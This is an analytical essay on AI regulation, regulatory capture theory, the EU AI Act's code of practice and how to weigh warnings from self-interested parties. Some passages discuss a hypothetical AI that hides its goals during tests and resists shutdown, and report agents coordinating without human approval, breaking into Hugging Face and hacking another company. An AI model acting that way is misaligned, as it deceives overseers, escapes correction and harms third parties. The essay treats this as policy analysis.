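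Catalini concedes that a shortage of chips may increase concentration in the short run. That matters if the post on escape velocity is right, because a lead of a few years might be enough. AI also already helps to build its successors, which railways could not do. History therefore supports Catalini's argument better for ordinary commercial technologies than for an AI that can do most research itself.

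Whether open models help attackers or defenders more may depend on the danger. Catalini thinks it is already clear that they help defenders more in cybersecurity, though Amodei denies this. Catalini also says biology might be different. A company can install a software patch overnight, while a country needs months to vaccinate its people. Catalini would respond to the biological danger by controlling the equipment and materials needed to make a pathogen.

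Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) notes that no company can recall an open model after releasing it, so restriction is usually easier to undo than release. But a company or government that has passed escape velocity could refuse to give up its power, so waiting may be irreversible too. Baker said the matter was settled because almost every leading company except Anthropic had signed a letter in support of open models from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatures are evidence of what those companies want, but they don't resolve any of the questions in the table.

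Both slogans also leave out some options. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes turning both companies into public agencies overseen by Congress. This would take power from private owners but give the government the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, so its merits depend heavily on whether Congress could supervise the agencies in practice. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez also reject the choice between a few dominant labs and powerful open models without adequate safety oversight.

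### A danger under any distribution of power

Everything so far depends on somebody controlling the AI. Suppose engineers build a system that pursues goals nobody gave it, hides this during tests and can stop people from switching it off. It would be dangerous whether it was owned by a monopoly, an elected government or a workers' cooperative. Being elected would give the government the right to run the system, but no control over it.

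Spreading power could even increase the risk. If each organisation that builds such a system has an independent 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance that at least one of a hundred builders does so is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A government can reduce the number of builders, perhaps to zero, and require them to use the best safety methods. But if no known method gets each builder's risk below 1%, no law or change of ownership will do so until somebody invents a better method.

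The incident at OpenAI gives the objection a real example. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) cites an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein observed that the company's agents posted hundreds of thousands of messages to each other without once asking a human whether they should be coordinating. Meta had a similar failure despite its views on openness. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Competition may have led either company to take less care, but both needed better ways to control their models regardless.

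In the best-known reply, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper argues that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems and if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. Nuclear technology shows how demanding these conditions are. Reactors and bombs reliably do what their users want, yet the world remains in danger of nuclear war. Casper expects powerful AI to spread until some of its developers are malicious or reckless, so he prioritizes stronger government, transparency and preparation for disasters.

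This argues convincingly that technical success would leave institutional problems unsolved, but it does not show that technical success is unnecessary. One critic, in a comment on the essay, compared alignment research to designing high-security laboratories for dangerous viruses. Some scientists work without the proper precautions, but that is no reason to stop developing those precautions, because the world needs both safe methods and people who use them.

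Casper agreed that such methods are worth having, but held that alignment is more likely than not already good enough. The case for moving effort away from alignment depends heavily on that estimate. The events of July 2026 are evidence against the estimate, although they do not prove that current methods would fail with a more careful developer. The nuclear comparison does not help here either, because a bomb cannot resist the people who want to dismantle it.

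Another critic argued that the institutional problems may not last, since much more intelligent systems could solve most coordination problems within a few decades. Greater intelligence would help people find agreements that benefit everyone, but it would be less help to the weaker side when the stronger side gains more by taking what it wants than by agreeing.

Alignment could increase that danger. AI systems that did exactly what their owner wanted would not escape, but they would also provide the obedient soldiers and officials that a coup requires. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and to have those models audited for secret loyalties. Engineers still have to develop reliable ways to do both, and auditors will need enough access to the models to find a loyalty that the company itself has hidden.

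## Regulatory capture and what counts as evidence of it

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, an idea economists developed in the 1970s to explain why industries sometimes welcome the rules that govern them. People allege capture far more often than they prove it, partly because George Stigler, the University of Chicago economist who made the idea famous, set a low standard of proof.

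Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Most later discussion of capture starts from this article, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

An industry may ask the state for money, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products or fixed prices. Stigler thought limits on competitors were often worth more than money. American oil import quotas, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash. In his view, refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted. Economists call such limits barriers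 to entry, a term for anything that makes it harder for new firms to compete with established ones.

### Why small groups out-organise large ones

Stigler argued that a democracy can keep such quotas, even though consumers greatly outnumber refiners, because most voters never learn enough about them to object. Voters choose representatives who decide hundreds of matters, and studying any one matter takes time that a voter could spend better elsewhere.

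Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $2 a year and brings five companies $20 million each. Consumers lose $200 million and the companies gain only $100 million, so the rule is bad for the country. But an hour spent reading about the rule is probably worth more to a consumer than the $2. One company could pay for a $10 million lobbying campaign by itself and still come out $10 million ahead.

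The number of companies also matters. If 1,000 companies shared the same $100 million, each would gain $100,000, and none would pay for the campaign alone. Each would rather let the others pay, because it would benefit from the rule anyway. ProMarket (2021), the online magazine of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups overcome the problem more easily. The companies at the frontier of AI are such a group, and each may stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the wording of a law.

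Stigler tested the theory on American trucking and found that it fit fairly well. In the early 1930s, every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and where the roads were better. The first two patterns suggest that interest groups mattered, but the third is what we would expect from a government protecting its roads.

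His test on occupational licences gave weaker results. He expected large and urban occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier because they had more votes and could organise more easily. He estimated 22 such effects across 11 occupations. Nine were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he called the results "not robust".

Stigler also thought that smaller firms sometimes gain more from regulation than the largest ones, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil scheme, the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. The exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53 is therefore consistent with his theory, although it counts against the simpler claim that the biggest developers write every rule to suit themselves.

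### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory leaves out people who campaign for a rule without expecting to profit from it. His colleague Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, concedes that it has no role for public-interest advocates such as Greenpeace, according to another ProMarket essay.

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, many already knew it, and some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Yandle explained their fear in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day.

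In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers and Baptists want different details in a rule. A ban on selling alcohol on Sundays helps bootleggers, but an effective ban on drinking it would ruin them. This suggests that one can look for bootleggers by finding the parts of a rule that its moral purpose does not explain.

Yandle's best example is a 1977 American law that required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. Even stations that burned low-sulphur coal had to install them. The desire for clean air explains a limit on sulphur, but not why a station that could meet the limit with cleaner coal should also have to buy scrubbers. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states had an obvious reason to want this requirement, because it removed much of the advantage of cleaner western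 coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the law too.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the theory to AI, as the investor Marc Andreessen did in 2023. It casts AI safety advocates, many of whom it accepts are sincere, as the Baptists, and large developers as potential bootleggers who would gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Its best evidence concerns the developers' motive. The lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. A company under such pressure might well want the state to hold back its competitors, and firms that have not yet been founded cannot lobby against rules that would do so.

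The theory explains how large developers could capture AI policy, and their motive is a reason to investigate, but R Street gives no evidence that they have done so. It names no AI law that a large developer obtained in this way, and no provision that, like the scrubber requirement, is hard to justify on safety grounds but benefits established companies.

### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

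R Street and Sacks worry about companies that use strict rules to keep competitors out. A company may also profit by preventing or weakening a rule, or by persuading an agency not to enforce it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call this corrosive capture. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book they edited on regulatory capture, they judge that corrosive capture is probably much more common today than capture that raises barriers to entry.

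Moss and Carpenter think regulation has changed. Stigler wrote about agencies that each supervised one industry and could decide who entered it, such as the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Many newer rules protect health, safety or the environment across the whole economy. A company can rarely use these to shut out competitors, so it usually tries to reduce the cost of complying. The judge Richard Posner argues in their book that the word "capture" no longer fits, because companies now mostly fight regulation and seldom try to take it over. Moss and Carpenter reasonably keep the word, since the public can lose whether companies fight regulation or take it over.

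A single AI law could involve both kinds of capture. A large developer might support a requirement for expensive tests that it already carries out, which could create a barrier to entry, and seek weaker rules by opposing a clause that would make it pay for accidents. Someone looking for only one kind of capture would miss half of what the company was doing.

Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public is worse off. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its costs and *C* what the public loses because of capture. In the simplest version of their formula, capture is strong when

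*B* − *K* − *C* < 0

Suppose a rule on testing AI models would prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost $60 million a year to follow, for a net benefit of $40 million. If companies weaken the rule and reduce that benefit by $25 million, it is still worth $15 million a year, which the public would lose if the government repealed the rule because it was captured. If they reduce the benefit by $50 million, the rule does $10 million more harm than good each year, and the government should repeal or replace it. Replacement is the natural remedy for a rule that companies have weakened, because repeal would give them even more of what they wanted.

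R Street overlooks this distinction when it concludes from the danger of capture that private bodies may be the best way to govern AI. That conclusion follows only if capture is likely to be strong and private bodies resist it better. R Street expects private bodies to resist it better because one that vouched for unsafe models would lose its credibility and then its customers. It mentions credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings.

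### The two-part test

A definition that covers both strict and weak rules comes from the most thorough treatment of capture in AI policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, require two things:

1. The policy outcome goes against the public interest.
2. Industry produced that outcome by influencing policymakers through some identifiable mechanism, such as lobbying or offering officials jobs.

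An outcome can be a law, the way an agency enforces it, or the absence of any law. It is not capture when companies persuade a government to do something that benefits the public, or when a government makes a bad rule by mistake, without their help. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is desirable because regulators need information that only companies have.

Proving that an industry gained from a rule satisfies neither condition. Stigler, however, held that researchers should deduce what a policy was intended to do from what it actually did. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, recall the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so a researcher who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

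An industry can gain from a rule that serves the public. American law requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective. Patients benefit if this requirement keeps dangerous drugs off the market, and large companies benefit because they can afford to meet it far more easily than small ones. Peltzman treats that advantage as a drawback of a rule that may still do good on balance, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

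An industry can also gain from a regulator's decision without having influenced it. In 1927 the American radio regulator refused to open more frequencies for broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Historians long considered this a classic case of capture. Moss and a co-author reviewed the records and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations had little need to, since every major interest group supported the decision, including manufacturers and listeners, who wanted good reception on the radios they already owned.

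Evidence of influence can be just as misleading when it stands alone. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated the industry. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss note that his letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows only what one interested observer expected. To find out whether Olney was right, a historian has to examine what the commission did.

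Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard than Wei and colleagues. They also require that the industry intended to move policy away from the public interest, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. They admit that researchers may miss some cases as a result, but accept this because false accusations are currently more common. Requiring intent seems too strict for what the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. If an official adopts a company's view of AI after years of attending the same conferences as its staff and having friends in common with them, the public may suffer even though nobody intended it.

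The requirement about causes is much harder to give up. Engstrom (2013) observes that every argument about capture depends on a difficult counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the influence. Suppose the first draft of an AI law requires an outside audit every three months, companies lobby against this, and the final law requires one a year. If there are only enough qualified auditors for one audit a year, the legislature might have made the same change without the lobbying, even though the lobbying looks decisive.

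### Whose public interest?

The two-part test does not define the public interest. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for regulation of general-purpose AI. Most mentioned preventing harm, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and giving communities more power. A rule that serves one of these goals can easily damage another.

The definition of capture therefore involves the same dispute about values. In the earlier example, the assessors for the hospitals and the security firm agreed on a 5% probability that the model was dangerous but disagreed about delaying its release. If developers lobby successfully for a law that permits release at 5%, the hospitals' assessor will think industry brought about an outcome against the public interest, while the security firm's assessor will think companies gave the legislature good advice.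 Reading every email the lobbyists sent might not resolve their disagreement.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to state a conception of the public interest that others can challenge and perhaps prove wrong. They do not choose between measuring that interest by what democratic majorities repeatedly support and measuring it by economic welfare. Stating a conception does not end the disagreement, but it lets readers see whether they disagree about lobbying or about the goals of the law.

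In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed. An agency is then captured if special interests have turned it away from the purposes the law gave it. This definition works well for enforcement, because a researcher can compare an agency's decisions with its instructions. It works badly when the industry may have shaped the statute itself, as Stigler believed industries often did, and it cannot be applied when companies have prevented a statute from passing. That is a serious gap for AI in the United States, where much of the argument is about whether Congress should legislate.

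A claim of capture is most convincing when the outcome is bad on any plausible view of the public interest. An exemption for one named company, for instance, would be hard to defend on grounds of safety, innovation or fairness. A claim that depends on ranking safety above innovation may still be right, but whoever makes it also has to defend the ranking.

### Interviews and news reports

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European organisations. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

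| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Share helpful information and withhold the rest | 9 |

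Agenda-setting resembles the form of power Bachrach and Baratz described, in which a group keeps inconvenient matters from coming up for decision. One interviewee said that the use of AI in policing, surveillance and war had escaped notice because attention had gone to text and image generators. If so, lobbying records would contain little evidence of it.

Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, as Moss and Carpenter would expect. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One thought developers did not yet have this aim because they had not made money from their products. That reason no longer holds, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown since. The other said that legal barriers are irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point about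 companies trying to reach the frontier, but not about small firms that adapt existing models, for which compliance costs could matter a great deal.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against drawing that conclusion. Their sample was small and not random, and they did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some of their answers. The study counted the interviews in which people treated a mechanism as important, and these counts don't measure how often companies use the mechanism or whether it works. Because no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, interviewees could say little about capture in enforcement.

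In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms, from bribery and lobbying to exaggerating what a technology can do, and checked 100 articles for them. They took 25 articles at random from a collection compiled by experts, and 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

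These figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Before the two readers discussed the articles, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 and no mechanisms in common in 35. Discussion corrects oversights, but such low initial agreement suggests that other readers could have reached a noticeably different total.

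Many of the 27 mechanisms would also fail the two-part test. A company that trains a model on books without permission may be breaking copyright law, but it has not changed the law. A company that complains publicly about red tape is trying to influence policy, but its complaint may be justified. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they write that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. The first statement describes their evidence better. Their list is most useful as a guide to where an investigator should look.

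### The European code of practice and the "simplification" of the AI Act

The European Union is a better place to apply the test, because it has passed a law and then reconsidered parts of it. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups.

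Birhane and colleagues repeat critics' allegations that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional, and that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the act had fully taken effect. In a summary of their paper, they add that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly called for deregulation in October 2025.

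The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It said that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. It also said that simpler rules would lower costs, particularly for smaller firms, and make Europe more competitive.

Carpenter's method of consulting the statute gives a divided answer on whether these outcomes went against the public interest. The AI Act aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Making the assessment of risks to human rights optional fits badly with the second aim, and the act's definition of "systemic risk", the kind of risk the code addresses, expressly mentions fundamental rights. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, so a defender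 of the code could reply that discrimination by a hiring system belongs under the rules for high-risk uses. That reply became weaker once the Commission proposed to postpone those rules.

The delay is easier to defend on its own. Companies cannot follow an unfinished standard, and a short postponement could serve both aims of the act. But job applicants would go without the protection during the delay, so its length matters.

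There is good evidence that companies tried to influence the AI Act. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues reported that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission held in 2023. Cédric O, a former senior French official with a stake in the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Other interviewees described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power at which stricter duties begin. However, all of this happened before the drafting of the code and the proposal to simplify the act. The number of meetings also measures companies' access to the Commission, not whether it granted their requests.

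The evidence does not show what would have happened without lobbying. The Commission might have postponed the rules anyway because the standards were late. Many national governments had their own reason to favour lighter rules, since they hoped to attract AI companies. The drafters of the code knew that developers could decline to sign it, and a strict code would not protect anyone if no developer signed.

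But industry influence may lie behind each of these explanations. One interviewee at a European think tank suspected that companies were deliberately slowing down the bodies that write the standards. If so, the industry helped cause the delay that the Commission later cited. Others said that lobbyists appealed to governments' national pride in local AI companies. A developer that threatens not to sign a code is also exerting influence, even without hiring a lobbyist.

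It is reasonable to suspect capture on this evidence, but too early to assert it. Researchers could learn more by comparing successive drafts of the code with the comments that the drafters received. The case for capture would be much stronger if the drafters repeatedly gave way on points that only companies had raised, without a reason that independent experts found convincing. It would be weaker if the drafters had rejected most of the companies' requests, or if the weakest passages reflected what governments had wanted from the start. For the postponed rules, the minutes of the standards bodies might show who caused the delay. Once the standards are ready, researchers can also check the Commission's own explanation by seeing whether it lets the rules take effect or finds another reason to wait.

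## Criticising a regulation without dismissing the danger

Suppose someone compared every draft of the European code of practice with the companies' comments and proved that developers had captured it. The Commission would have good reason to rewrite the code, but nobody could conclude that the models it covers are safe. Arguments about AI regulation often run four questions together:

1. Is the danger real?
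2. Would this rule reduce it?
3. Is the reduction worth what the rule costs?
4. Do the rule's advocates profit from it?

A company that makes smoke alarms would profit from a law requiring one in every home, and house fires do kill people. A company that makes stickers to block radiation from mobile phones would also profit from a law requiring them, although there is no good evidence that the radiation hurts anyone. Knowing that a company would profit from a regulation therefore doesn't tell us whether the danger is real.

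It does not settle the other two either. The alarm law might save many lives cheaply, or it might require an expensive model that works no better than a cheap one. In that case, the manufacturer's profit would help to explain the requirement, just as the interests of eastern coal producers help to explain the scrubber rule, even though sulphur really was bad for people's lungs.

### Believers and doubters on both sides

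People who accept the danger often want laws against it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, points out that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI more capable than humans behaves as its developers intend. He wants governments to start on laws and treaties now, because these take years and nobody can say when such an AI will arrive.

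People can accept the danger without supporting a particular bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the technical problems of AI safety are unsolved and that Anthropic's safety culture, though relatively strong, is inadequate. Yet in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted to be not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

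Other people doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe but still want it regulated. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who regards talk of AI as an existential threat as a diversion, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who would focus on misinformation, biased data and lost privacy. In 2023 Gebru and three co-authors called for regulation requiring companies to disclose their training data.

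Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, wrote in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". He opposes new rules until researchers establish a "marginal risk", meaning a new class of danger that calls for a different kind of policy.

### Where a claim comes from

Anyone who concludes that a danger is imaginary because somebody profits from the warning commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false solely by its source. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene's molecule is a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source for a chemical theory, but independent experiments show that the molecule is a ring.

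Motive matters much more when people have to take somebody's word. If Anthropic publishes a test that any laboratory can repeat, sceptics can check the result themselves, whatever the company's financial interests. If it reports only that an unreleased model alarmed its staff, outsiders have to rely on the company's honesty and judgement, and its interests could affect both. Many cases fall in between, because a company can publish true results and leave out the dull ones. A reader who knows that the company profits from alarm has reason to ask how many tests it ran and how many it reported.

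### What a warning is worth

The value of a warning depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. Let *p* be the probability of the danger before anyone speaks, *a* the chance that the speaker would warn if the danger is real, and *b* the chance that they would warn if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after a warning is

*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

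Suppose that *p* is 20%, and that a company which profits from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. Its warning raises the probability that the danger is real to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. A warning from a disinterested expert, for whom the corresponding probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, raises it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The table adds a company that would lose money by warning and therefore rarely does. All the figures are invented.

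| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Disinterested expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| Company that loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 79% | 15% |

Self-interest makes the first company's warning much weaker evidence than the expert's, but the warning still raises the probability of danger a little. If the company would warn regardless of the facts, *a* and *b* would be equal and the probability would stay at 20%. It would fall below 20% only if the company were more likely to warn about a harmless product than a dangerous one. This is possible, since a company that fears lawsuits may hide a real danger, while a company with a dull product may boast that it is dangerous. But anyone who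 alleges this pattern needs evidence beyond the profit motive, which explains why a company would warn without cause but not why it would stay silent about a real danger.

Warnings from several companies are weaker evidence than they seem if the companies share a motive. If the probabilities in the first row applied to each of three companies, and each decided independently whether to warn, their three warnings would raise the probability to 46%. If all three made the same commercial calculation, it would stay near 27%.

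The argument is therefore largely about *b*, and Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives two kinds of evidence that *b* is low. First, the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed, so a wish to sell AI or shut out competitors can hardly explain those early warnings. Second, experts outside the companies are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more.

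This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. The founders' early views may have led them to start their companies, in which case their later warnings add little to an opinion they already held. The survey is more useful because the researchers had less to gain, though their answers are still informed guesses about something that has never happened.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

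A warning against the speaker's own interest can be stronger evidence of danger than a neutral expert's warning, as the last row of the table illustrates. A company that would lose money by warning of a danger would almost never do so if the danger weren't real. It would usually stay silent even about a real danger, so its silence is poor evidence of safety.

Employees who resign are the nearest real examples. Swoboda and colleagues recall that Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so he could criticise the company freely. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days.

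Someone who resigns to warn about AI gives up a salary, so it seems unlikely that they are protecting their employer's market share. But they may gain an audience or a new career, and one such resignation would not be surprising even if there were no danger. If each of 2,000 employees had a 0.1% chance of leaving with a warning when there was no danger, the chance that at least one did so would be 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86). A resignation is much better evidence when the person explains what they saw, because others can check it.

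### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known case that commercial interests drive AI regulation comes from *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that the investor Marc Andreessen published in June 2023 on the website of a16z, which he co-founded. He applied Yandle's theory to AI. The Baptists are people who sincerely fear an existential catastrophe, and the bootleggers are opportunists who want protection from competitors. He argued that the bootleggers tend to win even when the Baptists are right, and he gave banking reform as an example. After the financial crisis of 2008, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but by Andreessen's account the big banks co-opted it and are now much larger.

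The danger in Andreessen's example was real, because the crisis had already happened. If the big banks did take over the reform, Dodd-Frank was a bad response to a serious problem. The example therefore supports a warning about how governments write rules, but gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

The evidence that the act protected the big banks is also incomplete. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), another a16z essay, adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since the act passed. But the number of American commercial banks had already fallen by more than half between the mid-1980s and 2010, so many of the small ones would probably have closed anyway. On AI, Andreessen said in a podcast that "big companies" wanted a government-protected cartel. Confino (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* that an a16z spokesperson,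 asked which companies he meant, declined to give examples.

Andreessen acknowledged that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", so he also argued against the danger directly. He held that AI is mathematics and code, not a living thing, so it has no goals and will no more come alive and want to kill anyone than a toaster will. Bengio replies to arguments of this kind that a system's abilities and goals are what matter, and that engineers already build goal-driven systems. A chess program is not alive, yet it plays to win. OpenAI's agents were not alive either, and they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident does not show that AI will cause extinction, but it shows that software can do serious things its owners never wanted.

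Andreessen had a better point when he asked what would falsify the hypothesis of a catastrophe and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. Companies' capability thresholds are a vague attempt to answer the second question.

He then returned to motives, writing that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering panic is probably a bootlegger. This stretches the term too far, because a university researcher who studies AI risk has nothing to sell that a licensing rule would protect. A grant is a reason to discount the researcher's word somewhat, as with any interested witness, but not to ignore the research.

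The Decoder quotes Andreessen's conclusion that big companies must not be allowed to set up a protected cartel "due to incorrect claims of AI risk". Andreessen could have made his whole case against a cartel without calling the claims incorrect. A cartel could be a terrible response even to a correct claim, if it left a few careless companies in charge and stopped anyone safer from replacing them. If he had not denied the danger, many safety researchers would have been on his side.

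### The accusers' interests

People who allege capture often have interests too. Confino notes that Andreessen was an early investor in Facebook and sat on the board of its parent company, Meta. His firm invests in technology start-ups, and McCune writes that it built a political programme to defend them against this sort of regulation. The same arithmetic applies to their denials. Suppose an investor would call the danger imaginary with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.95 if it is not. The denial then lowers the probability that the danger is real from 20% to about 17%, so it is weak evidence, as the self-interested company's warning was.

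Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the claim that safety concerns are a sophisticated "psyop", perhaps on behalf of big technology companies. Johnston, who runs a campaign group called the Midas Project, grants that many well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. Bengio writes that those who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in speeding up AI. That may well be true, but it doesn't refute their arguments, just as Andreessen's remark about paid doomers doesn't refute Bengio's.

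Some critics who want more regulation have their own version of Andreessen's story, in which talk of extinction helps AI companies by distracting lawmakers from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, looked for the effects this argument predicts and found little evidence of them. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT explained both the investment and the worry about AI. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks and signed several about deepfakes and other current problems. A few examples from two years cannot rule out some distraction, and they accept that there may be trade-offs. Even if talk of extinction does distract lawmakers, the danger could still be real.

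### "AI Regulation is Unsafe"

Maxwell Tabarrok made a stronger case against regulation by accepting that AI companies put the world at risk. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), posted on LessWrong, a web forum where many people who worry about AI catastrophe write, he argued that this risk is not enough to justify more government control. He expected politicians to ignore the harm from an existential catastrophe because most of it would fall outside any one country and after the next election. But they have strong reasons to build weapons and to please well-organised groups.

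Tabarrok gave two historical examples. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while racing each other to build bombs. Environmentalists won strict American laws in the 1970s. Oil and gas projects later got exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act that solar and wind farms did not, and the act now slows the move away from fossil fuels. He expected AI safety campaigners to do no better.

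Both examples concern the second and third questions. They are good evidence that a rule can work against its purpose, but they don't show what would have happened without one. Private companies might have spread nuclear material more widely without regulation, and American air and water might be dirtier without the environmental laws.

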